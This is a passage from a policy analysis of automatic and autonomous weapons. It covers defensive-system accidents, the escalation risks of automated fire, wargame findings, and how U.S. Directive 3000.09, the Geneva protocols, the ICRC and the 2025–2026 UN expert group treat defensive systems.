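| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | The captain decided, on poor data | Knowing that the friend-or-foe system had failed | 0 |

Only the F/A-18 shot down in 2003 may have been engaged fully automatically. In the Tornado's case, a fixed rule produced the mistake and people accepted it. About 466 of the 478 deaths in the table followed decisions by a captain or an operator to fire at an airliner. This doesn't show that automatic fire is safer, because crews seldom leave a long-range system in automatic mode where airliners are flying, and nobody knows how many airliners it would have destroyed if they had.

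The accidents in the table also give little support to the idea that a person's approval is enough to prevent a disaster. On the Vincennes, people introduced the error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to catch an error and did not. Automation bias could explain the Patriot crew's failure, but it hardly explains what happened on the Vincennes, where the crew believed one another instead of their screens.

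Failures to identify friendly or civil aircraft recur across these years. The Vincennes attributed another aircraft's transponder reply to an airliner, the Tornado's transponder probably failed, and the Gettysburg's own equipment was broken. Each time, those who fired found the lack of a reassuring signal suspicious. Better identification would reduce mistakes in both manual and automatic modes, and it may matter more than the choice between them.

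People also shoot down friendly aircraft without using automatic defences. Abraham (2026) recalls in *Iran war* that American fighter pilots destroyed two of their own army's helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The Defense Science Board counted a third mistake in the 2003 campaign besides Patriot's two. The pilot of a crewed American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. This engagement was offensive, but it happened under much the same confusion as Patriot's mistakes.

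### Rates, successes and missing cases

Patriot's record in 2003 looks much better when measured per sortie than per target. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, so the risk to a pilot on an average flight was about one in 20,500. But if Patriot engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18% of its known targets were friendly, which indicates how far a commander could trust its choice of target. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on only two accidents. By the usual statistical method, the underlying risk per sortie could plausibly have been anywhere from about an eighth to three and a half times the observed rate.

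The number of sorties is only a rough measure of how often friendly aircraft were exposed to the batteries, because many flights never came near one while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error each time could produce a few shootdowns.

In the same campaign, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot therefore seems likely to have saved more lives than the three it took. But this does not excuse the criteria that led it to shoot down the Tornado, because narrower criteria could still have covered all nine missiles.

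The defences have also had successes in the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 American and Bahraini forces intercepted three ballistic missiles fired at Bahrain, while two fired at Kuwait fell short or broke up. Three days later Iran fired seven more at the two countries. American forces intercepted six and the seventh did not reach its target, according to OPB's *U.S. military says it shot down Iranian drones launched toward Gulf allies* (2026). These figures come from the American military and measure how well the defences stop missiles, not how often they would fire at something harmless.

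The Red Sea record is incomplete in the same way. By the night the Gettysburg mistakenly fired two missiles at friendly jets, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Comparing those numbers doesn't show how rare such mistakes are, because the larger one counts attempted attacks rather than engagements by ships and leaves out the friendly flights that ships tracked and correctly ignored.

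There is no reliable count of how often the Harpy, the V2U or the drones near Bakhmut autonomously selected a target in attacks, or how often they chose the wrong one. Defensive systems have been used for decades on many ships and bases, so they have had far more time to cause accidents that people know about.

The chance that a mistake becomes known also differs. A simple way to see the effect is:

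known mistakes = harmless objects encountered × chance of engaging each × chance that the mistake becomes known

Suppose a defensive system encounters 100,000 harmless aircraft and wrongly engages one in 10,000. If 90% of its mistakes become public, it will have nine known accidents. Suppose also that an attack drone encounters 1,000 harmless vehicles and wrongly engages one in 100. If only 10% of its mistakes become public, it will have one known accident. The drone looks nine times safer in a list of accidents, although it is 100 times as likely to engage any harmless object it encounters. These figures are invented, and others would make the drone the safer weapon, so a raw count of accidents cannot show which weapon is safer.

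Mistakes by defensive systems are probably reported more often than mistakes by offensive ones. When a battery destroys a friendly jet, its own side has lost an aircraft, and often an ally or a family demands an explanation. When an airliner is shot down, a passenger list shows who was on board. An attack drone's victims are usually on enemy territory, where the attacker cannot investigate and the enemy has its own reasons to blame the drone. The attacker may also call a civilian vehicle a military one, and nobody may be able to prove otherwise.

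Reporting on defensive systems has gaps too. The Gettysburg's targeting of a third jet became public only because the cruiser hit another one. In Bahrain, outside researchers helped establish whose missile had probably exploded over the houses, after both governments had blamed an Iranian drone. Several early explanations of these accidents were wrong or incomplete, including the claims that the airliner in 1988 was diving and that the Yugiri had a mechanical fault. Anyone who compiled a list from early news reports would misclassify some cases.

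Accident records are better at showing how a system can fail than how often it does. The tapes from the Vincennes recorded the airliner's altitude and transponder code and the buttons that many of the operators pressed, so investigators could tell that the system had tracked the airliner correctly while the crew was reporting a diving fighter. A single-use attack drone usually destroys its recording when it destroys its target, so unless it transmits its data first, its owner may know only that it did not return.

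## Whether automatic defence makes escalation less likely

None of the accidents with defensive systems described so far started a war, but all the military aircraft they hit belonged to the same side as the weapon or to an ally. A mistaken shot at a rival's aircraft during a crisis could start one. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, write that weapons can make peace less stable by feeding an arms race, or by making it more likely that a crisis becomes a war or that a war grows. Supporters of automatic defence argue that it calms a crisis.

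### A response that waits for an attack

A ship's automatic gun fires only when something flies at the ship, so it doesn't threaten a rival who sends nothing towards it. If the rival's pilots know how close they may come, they can keep clear. A crew that trusts its defences also has less reason to attack first out of fear of being hit.

Simple arithmetic shows when that last point holds. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is about to attack, *A* the losses a commander expects if it attacks first, and *R* the losses the commander expects after striking first. Waiting costs *p* × *A* on average, so striking first costs less only if:

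*p* > *R* / *A*

If a commander expected to lose 200 lives in an enemy attack and 100 by striking first, and counted only those losses, he or she would strike when more than 50% sure that an attack was coming. If automatic defences cut the 200 to 80 and left the 100 unchanged, waiting would be better even if the attack were certain. But defences also stop some of the missiles fired in retaliation, which reduces the losses from striking first. They make escalation less likely only if they reduce the losses from an enemy attack by a larger proportion. A ship's gun probably does, because it protects against a surprise attack on the ship, while most of the losses from starting a war would fall on other ships and bases.

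A fixed response may also deter people from approaching. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous weapons programmed to fire at any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. If the weapons work reliably and the approaching side knows it, both sides can foresee what will happen if a craft comes that close. Sacks calls this "tripwire deterrence" and considers it the most stable arrangement.

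The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the same idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Keating (2026) recounts in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. He imagined President Kennedy programming the ships blockading Cuba to fire at any Soviet vessel that tried to get through. This would have been like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, so that only the other driver can swerve. But Kennedy would also have given up the chance to reconsider if a Soviet captain had misunderstood the order or lost contact with Moscow. Horowitz doubts that militaries would readily accept this, because they place such a high value on controlling decisions in a crisis.

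### When only one side knows the rule

The tripwire is stable only while both sides know about it. If the weapons are reliable but the other side doesn't know that, its commanders have to guess whether crossing the line is dangerous. If they wrongly believe the weapons are reliable, the bluff works until they begin to doubt it. In Sacks's worst case, the weapons are unreliable and the owner hasn't communicated what they will do, so neither side knows what will happen.

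Sacks argues that open testing would strengthen deterrence more than it would weaken it, despite the military case for secrecy. As a compromise, a navy could announce only the distance at which its ships may fire automatically. That would not help much if the rival refused to recognise the zone, or if the navy had let earlier intruders pass unharmed.

States have agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but wrote them for crews. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that existing agreements either leave out uncrewed vessels or require precautions that such vessels cannot take, such as posting a lookout. It also reports that players in a game run by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own uncrewed craft even if China refused to follow them or cheated. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and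 the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about systems that use machine learning. A ship's gun with hand-written rules would apparently fall outside the agreement, although its settings can surprise a pilot just as badly.

### Machines that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer are most worried about two swarms of armed drones that face each other at close range in a crisis. Each swarm's software would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and might counter-attack to avoid losing its drones. Those signs could be false, such as sunlight that a sensor misidentifies as a rocket flame. Rivals could not test beforehand how their swarms would interact.

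They point to similar runaway reactions between trading programs. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped make American share prices fall sharply within minutes, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No comparable authority can impose a pause on states in a crisis. During the Cold War, people had at least ten minutes or so to check false warnings of nuclear attack, and each time they held back.

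This argument does not directly apply to ship guns, which Altmann and Sauer classify as "automatic" and distinguish from the weapons they fear. They add that the boundary between the two is blurred, because some advanced automatic systems already shoot back at the source of incoming fire.

That ability matters a great deal. Let *g* be the average number of shots that each shot draws in reply. The expected total after one shot is:

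1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

If *g* is one half, the total never exceeds two and the exchange dies out. If *g* is two, five rounds of replies bring the total to 63, provided that neither side runs out of munitions. A system that fires only at munitions tends to keep *g* low, because the other side has nothing to answer unless it mistakes an interceptor for an attack. A system that fires back at ships or launchers sends new munitions towards the other side, which may then do the same. Two ships with automatic return fire could therefore start a battle by themselves, which would be very unlikely if their guns shot down only missiles.

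### Strong shields and first strikes

With nuclear weapons, a defence can reduce the losses from striking first by much more than the losses from waiting. Suppose two states have 200 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80% of the other's. A state that strikes first faces the 40 missiles that survive, instead of the 200 it may face if it waits. If each arriving missile causes the same loss, *R* / *A* is 20%.

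In the next case, one state also has 30 interceptors, each of which stops one missile. If it waits, 170 missiles may get through, compared with only ten if it strikes first. The ratio falls to about 6%, so striking first appears better than waiting even when the state is much less certain that it will be attacked. No sane leader would accept ten nuclear explosions, so the arithmetic exaggerates the temptation to strike first. But the other state cannot be sure how its rival reasons. It may build more missiles, or prepare to launch them on warning before they can be destroyed. Similar fears underlie Chinese and Russian objections to Golden Dome.

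Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. The article is about AI in general, not missile defence, and Horowitz stresses that evidence is scarce. But if the argument is right, a missile defence system that made a rival doubt its ability to retaliate could push that rival towards faster and more automatic responses.

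Defences also influence what the other side buys. Altmann and Sauer note that militaries study swarms partly as a way to saturate automatic defences, and that Russia was reportedly alarmed by an American proposal to use stealthy drones for missile defence. The Belfer Center expects America's build-up of autonomous weapons to encourage China to build more of these weapons and more defences against them, starting a race that China might win because of its manufacturing capacity.

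### RAND's wargame

The American research organisation RAND tried out some of these ideas in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to escalation that was just as fast.

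In Fukuda's 2020 account of the game for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan and the United States held a large naval exercise after an American cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched. It then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began a submarine campaign that led to the sinking of an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and it shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, whose defences stopped only some of them, and the fleet withdrew.

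Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage. RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's summary, however, the turning points look more like misread signals and human decisions than machines acting too fast for people to control. The automatic missile defences did not provoke any escalation. According to RAND, players changed their systems' settings partly to signal resolve, and in this case the signal seems to have done no harm.

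RAND concluded that, in general, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are at risk, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are at risk. A crewed aircraft approaching a crewed ship in automatic mode falls into the category where escalation is most likely. Fukuda nevertheless considers air defences less worrying than offensive systems, particularly if an operator can intervene.

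One game shows only one course that events might take. Other players could have ignored the lone destroyer or spared the submarine, and the game used no real weapons. RAND called its study exploratory and asked for more games. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against answering questions about deterrence and escalation with games designed to study combat. According to War on the Rocks, part of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how the players reason, and RAND's game can fairly be read that way.

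In 2023, CSIS ran a set of games with a stronger design, a randomised trial in which experienced national security professionals received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, the report on the games, found that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to affect players' assessment of the risk of escalation. This is better evidence about people's fears than about how two weapons would interact.

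Keating took part in a more recent game, which the Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. Players acting as Chinese leaders had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated their ships' defences and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required a person to approve each shot. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans on a US vessel. American ships then began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and China and the United States came close to war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game cannot show how likely one is, but it suggests that the consequences would be hard to contain even when leaders had required human approval.

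### A patrol aircraft approaches a ship

The following case uses invented figures. Two states are in a crisis, and neither has fired a shot.

1. Officers choose the ship's rules before it sails. On American ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior sailors prepares packages of automatic behaviour for each deployment, and the captain activates them, according to Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. This ship's package allows fire at anything within 30 kilometres that is still approaching and gives no friendly reply. The board was thinking of missiles.
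2. Intelligence officers warn of a missile attack. The captain activates the package and tells all aircraft by radio to stay 50 kilometres away, but does not reveal that the ship may fire automatically.
3. A rival patrol aircraft with nine people aboard approaches at 150 metres a second to photograph the ship. Its crew ignored a similar warning last week and came to no harm, so they fly on. They cover the 20 kilometres between the announced line and the real one in a little over two minutes.
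4. The ship fires. An interceptor averaging 900 metres a second meets the aircraft after about 29 seconds. The sailors can save it only if they realise the mistake in that time and can order the interceptor to destroy itself.
5. The rival's commanders see a missile leave the ship and their aircraft disappear over international waters. They cannot tell whether a government, a captain or a program made the decision. The ship's government says it was an accident, but it would probably say that after a deliberate attack too.
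6. One of the rival's warships is 40 kilometres away. If its automatic system fires only at munitions, it does nothing, and leaders have time to talk. If its rules allow return fire at any ship that launches a missile, its own missile arrives in a little over two minutes, and both governments may hear of the battle after it has begun.

The ship did not need automatic fire against this target. At its speed, the aircraft would have taken another 200 seconds to reach the ship from the 30-kilometre line, long enough for the captain to call again or have someone check the aircraft through a camera. Limiting automatic fire to targets moving at 200 metres a second or more would have spared the aircraft and still covered most anti-ship missiles, though slow drones would then have needed a different rule or an operator's approval. The aircraft might have launched a missile, but the ship could have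 fired at that missile, which would have been much clearer evidence of an attack.

A captain in full control might still have fired, as the captain of the Vincennes did. But with manual approval, a government order to hold fire could take effect at once, without anyone having to remember which package was active. Even if no automatic reply followed, leaders might have to decide under public pressure and with poor information. Keating reports that false information on social media pushed India and Pakistan towards more aggressive positions during their brief conflict in 2025.

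### A swarm sent to hunt launchers

Suppose that one of the states instead sends a hundred drones across the border to find and destroy missile launchers on lorries. Nobody could mistake this for a misunderstanding about a zone. Because people have decided to attack, the swarm is less likely than the ship to start a fight that neither government wanted, unless its owner launched it in response to a false warning.

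The swarm's effect on the other side's nuclear forces is much more dangerous. The launchers may carry nuclear missiles, and China has some missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attacker aiming only at conventional weapons might hit nuclear ones. The other side could fear losing all its nuclear missiles and fire first. Altmann and Sauer argue that the possibility of such an attack would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even if the attacker doubted it would work.

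Horowitz gives good reasons to doubt that a drone swarm could destroy an opponent's mobile launchers. An attacker would have to track launchers across a large country all at once, pass on their positions and reach them before they moved. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can go more than eight kilometres in the ten minutes a distant missile might take to arrive. A drone already overhead could strike within 30 seconds, before the lorry had gone half a kilometre, so a swarm that finds and attacks its own targets would be more threatening than surveillance alone. But the swarm would still have to find nearly every launcher while the crews hid them and shot at the drones.

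The two cases also leave the other side with different choices. A pilot who knows about the ship's zone can turn away with little loss, and the captain can switch off automatic mode as soon as the crisis eases. Launcher crews cannot avoid drones that are searching for them, and a swarm without a radio link cannot be called off. A government might have only minutes to decide whether to use its missiles before it lost them, though people would probably still make that decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) considers it unlikely that any government will let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but it warns that machine speed and miscalculation could make people more likely to choose war.

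## Where governments, treaties and companies draw the line

If the ship that shot down the patrol aircraft had been American, the navy could have fielded its automatic system without special approval from senior Pentagon officials, because the system protected a crewed ship, fired at objects, and could be switched off by sailors on board. An American swarm sent to hunt launchers would have needed approval from three senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. The word "defense" therefore has a practical effect in American policy, but very little in the law on how armies may fight. In 2026, the states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva considered a definition based on purpose but did not adopt one.

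### Which American weapons skip senior review

The Department of Defense set out its exemptions from senior review in the first version of Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The January 2023 version keeps the basic exemption for supervised weapons defending against fast or massed attacks, but changes its limits in several places.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is in control** | A person supervises | An operator supervises and can stop an engagement |
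| **Permitted targets** | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| **What the weapon protects** | Crewed installations and vehicles, including ships and aircraft | The same, and also deployed vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard |
| **Where the weapon is** | At the installation or on board | It may be elsewhere and linked by a network |
| **What it defends against** | Time-critical or saturation attacks | The same where people are present; no such condition for uncrewed vehicles |

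The new wording about targets makes less difference than it seems to. Crewed aircraft and boats count as equipment, so both versions allow an exempt weapon to fire at them. Every aircraft in the accidents described earlier would have been a permitted kind of target.

The network clause matters more. A battery some distance from an airfield can now qualify for the exemption while relying on the airfield's radars. This can give the battery better information, as the inquiry into Patriot's mistakes recommended. But the person supervising the weapon may then be neither beside it nor at the place it protects, and a nearby crew is probably the best safeguard older defensive weapons have.

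The largest change concerns uncrewed vehicles. Under the 2012 text, a gun that chose its own targets to protect a robot boat had to go through senior review. The Department of Defense exempted such guns in 2023. The exemption for crewed ships and bases covers only "local defense" against time-critical or massed attacks, but the new one for uncrewed vehicles includes neither condition. Read literally, the directive makes it easier to skip review for a weapon that protects a machine than for one that protects a crew. A flow chart in the directive repeats the difference, so it is probably not a drafting error. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that "defending" a vehicle implies that something is attacking it, but the example of the robot dog that wanders up to a tank formation shows that this might not restrain anyone much.

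The difference is hard to justify by the harm that holding fire could do, since an empty boat has nobody aboard to be killed. If lives are all that counts, protecting the boat itself is not worth any risk to a harmless crew. Losing an uncrewed vehicle could indirectly lead to deaths if it was guarding people elsewhere or carrying equipment that soldiers need, but the exemption applies whether or not it is doing either.

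### What the review would have asked

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. They also check that a legal review has taken place and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly.

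In 2023 the department added a check on whether the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". This is the most important item on the list for a battery near an air route, but exempt batteries never go before the officials who would check it.

Exempt weapons, like all others, must undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and their design must allow for appropriate human judgement. Officials must record why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, both before development and before fielding. Commanders may not use it outside the exempt purposes without new approval. For example, a navy could not buy a gun as a missile defence and then set it to search for targets ashore without that approval. For weapons that do need senior review, the deputy secretary of defence can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

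The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use. The interceptor drone needs no senior review to guard a base, but the same model needs one if the army sends it to hunt enemy drones a few kilometres away, even though the classifier and its faults are the same. Treating the two uses differently is reasonable only where the hunting drone will meet more harmless objects than the one at the base.

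The exemption does not require the weapon's response to be fixed in advance. A supervised system that kept revising its own target profile could qualify as easily as Phalanx if it defended a crewed ship and fired only at equipment. Its developers would have great difficulty meeting the directive's testing rules, which require further testing when a weapon changes after its first operational tests. But those rules apply to every autonomous weapon, and this one would still be exempt from review by senior officials. The directive therefore bases the exemption on defensive use and addresses predetermination through testing, although people tend to treat the two properties as one.

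Many defensive systems could not meet the supervision requirement in practice. An operator must be able to stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a tank's gun fires small projectiles at anything approaching, the damage from one mistaken shot may be acceptable, and the crew can prevent a second. A long-range battery's first mistaken shot may destroy an airliner, which is unacceptable on any sensible reading, so its operator would have to catch the error before launch or be able to destroy the missile in flight.

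Patriot could probably have qualified for the exemption in 2003 if either version of the directive had existed then. It was an operator-supervised system that fired at objects to stop fast attacks on people, which is close to the description of the exempt class. Its overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles would then have been left to ordinary testing. An order of June 2026 called for an update of the directive, so the boundary could move again.

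### "Attack" in offence and in defence

The American exemption only affects who must approve a weapon. The law on how soldiers may use it makes no comparable distinction between offence and defence. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A battery that shoots at an aircraft approaching its own base is therefore carrying out an attack, just as a bomber is when it strikes a bridge.

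Several duties depend on that definition. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A crew therefore cannot excuse a careless shot on the grounds of self-defence. Much less is feasible in thirty seconds than in a day, so a defender under attack has more room for honest mistakes. This allowance comes from the shortage of time, so an attacker who had only thirty seconds would have it too. A defender who could have had thirteen minutes of warning might have to explain why he didn't use them.

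These duties are separate from the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, though people sometimes confuse the two. The Charter concerns whether a state may use force at all. A state that is lawfully defending itself must still obey the rules on attacks, and those rules protect an aggressor's soldiers as much as any others.

The protocol's rules on protecting civilians cover fighting on land and attacks from the sea or air against targets on land, but otherwise leave the existing law of naval and air warfare unchanged. A ship's gun that fires at an aircraft over the open ocean therefore comes mainly under that older law. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of experts published in 1994, defines an attack in nearly the same words, so the result is similar. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts some of its rules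 as binding custom.

Legal difficulties with automatic missile defence usually arise from what else the weapon might hit, since a missile is plainly a military object with nobody aboard. If an automatic battery destroyed an airliner, investigators would ask what its commander knew about the air traffic when switching it on, which settings were available, and whether anyone could have closed the airspace. The people responsible may have made their last real decision hours before the battery fired. In that case, the legal duty to take precautions applies to that earlier decision and to how well they could foresee its effects.

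### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against persons. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed effective human supervision and limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. These proposals did not refer to offence or defence.

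These proposals would still allow most ship guns but would ban some weapons that look entirely defensive. A border turret that shot people without an operator's approval would be illegal even if it never moved and everyone it shot was an infiltrator. A land-based gun that fires only at shells would be legal if its users kept to the limits. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. A civilian car that soldiers have borrowed would not qualify, because it is military only through its use. This restriction would rule out much of what a drone like the V2U might be sent to find on a road in Ukraine, but would hardly affect a missile defence battery.

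The two prohibitions leave a gap for an air-defence battery that might mistake an airliner for a bomber. An airliner is an object, so the battery is not an anti-personnel weapon. Whether the ban on unpredictable weapons covers it depends on how well its users understand its behaviour where they have put it. The same battery could therefore be legal in a closed airspace and illegal beside an open one. This is consistent with the accidents, which suggest that the danger depends on where a battery is used.

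In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) continued its campaign by issuing a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain, a week before government experts in Geneva had to finish their own text.

### The December draft

Those experts belong to a group set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They adopt texts only by consensus. Since 2023, their task had been to write elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems without deciding whether it would be binding.

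As of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) did not distinguish between offensive and defensive systems. It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It also said that a system is not excluded because a person has set the parameters of its targets. Under that wording, neither its defensive role nor its fixed target profile would exempt Phalanx, although people associate both properties with safe automatic weapons.

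Under the central prohibition, states would not use such a system if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Since an attack in the legal sense includes defensive fire, the rule would have covered a defensive battery as well as a drone that hunts for targets. It also comes close to requiring operational predictability, because a weapon that worked in use as it had in testing could still break the rule if its commander did not know what was flying nearby.

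The draft then listed measures that states should take. Four of them bear directly on whether a response is predetermined:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that people can anticipate and control the effects;
- ensuring that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time;
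- ensuring that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself;
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The measures in the first item describe an engagement envelope almost exactly, and the second item would stop a weapon from changing it. Together they would require every autonomous weapon to be largely predetermined, whichever side of the border it operated on. The draft did not treat this as enough to make a weapon acceptable, because a fixed envelope can be too large, as with the missile that followed a fixed formula but searched an ever-growing circle for its target.

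Restricting a weapon to a "defined perimeter" does not necessarily favour defence, because the term puts no limit on the perimeter's size and does not specify whose territory it encloses. The area that a Harpy's crew programs it to search is a defined perimeter, and so is a circle of 250 kilometres around an S-400 battery. For a ship's gun, the perimeter would have to move with the ship, and what is inside it would change from hour to hour. The measure would be useful mainly as a reminder to operators to find out who is inside the perimeter before they switch the weapon on.

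Most of these measures were things states "should" do, and the group recorded them as provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then presented changes to the text at an online meeting with observers on 28 January 2026.

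### What changed by September

In den Bosch, the chair, circulated a further revision on 3 September, with a day and a half of talks remaining. The transcript of that day's meeting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records why he had removed one paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. The December draft had a provision on manufacturing, under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it was treaty language. Changing it to "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so the chair deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

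He also changed a passage that would have had states ensure that people understood the weapons. Under the new wording, people need only be able to understand them, because nobody can guarantee what another person understands. The difference could matter a good deal for a crew that has excellent manuals but only two weeks of training. Hawley's account of Patriot is largely about operators who could have understood their system but did not.

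Switzerland called the revised text the minimum it could accept and wanted to keep a two-tier structure that would prohibit some systems and regulate others. France pointed out that the text was not a treaty. South Korea, whose industry makes the Super aEgis II, was ready to accept the text as it stood.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory committee the following week, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report affirms that the law of war applies and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance. Its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use of the weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances, so much of the text is still based on foreseeable effects.

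Supporters of a treaty thought the group had given up too much. Austria told the committee that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly finds that the report does not fully reflect three years of progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Russia told the committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide for itself how people would control them.

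### A definition based on capability

Paragraph 25 of the report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and technological components operating together in a combination that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of this paragraph. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said that the description does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for, or on its "primary function". The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. He did not name the states that had made them.

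Under the rejected wording, which depended on a weapon's primary function, a state could have argued that a defensive gun built to destroy missiles was not a lethal weapon system, because its main purpose is to hit objects with nobody aboard. The adopted wording covers the gun if it can select and engage a target in a way that kills someone. Phalanx almost certainly qualifies, because it can fire at crewed boats and cannot recognise a friendly jet. An active protection system on a tank might also qualify, because its blast can kill soldiers nearby, though a state could argue that the soldiers are not the target it engages.

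Nigeria had supported the capability wording as clear and technologically neutral at an earlier session that week, according to another UN transcript. The wording also has a practical advantage, because observers can learn something about what a weapon can do by examining it or watching it in use, but only its owner can tell them its purpose.

The report's requirements on control, testing and responsibility apply to any weapon that fits the definition, but fitting it is not a judgement on the weapon. A navy that already supervises its ship guns closely would have little to change. The requirements would most likely affect states that wanted to call a weapon defensive and then leave it on all night with little supervision.

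The chair also explained how the definition treats a group of targets. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, that is a specific group. If they give the weapon a category and it selects which objects in that category to strike, the system stays within the definition. American policy separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons at nearly the same point. Incoming missiles are usually a category, because nobody can identify each one before switching on the battery.

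Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the word "capable" may cover more than states intended. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with a weapon. They would have excluded a military weather station, for example, because a missile battery can fire without its reports. The final text refers only to components "operating together". In a network where any of several radars might find the target and any of several launchers might fire, the components that make up the weapon can change from one engagement to the next. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

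In a networked air defence, a battery may fire on a track supplied by a distant radar. If supplying the track makes the radar part of the weapon, a state party to Additional Protocol I might have to include it in the legal review that article 36 requires for new weapons. That would add to the burden of the review, but the radar's errors can cause the battery to fire just as the battery's own errors can. A review limited to the launcher would miss faults that shared tracking data can spread to every battery at once.

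Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it denied that the text created new obligations or required constant human control. It also understood one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is about as close as anyone on record came to a defensive exception. Turkey treated the combination of a response fixed in advance and a protective purpose as a reason for lighter control. Its understanding does not bind other states.

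### The Review Conference

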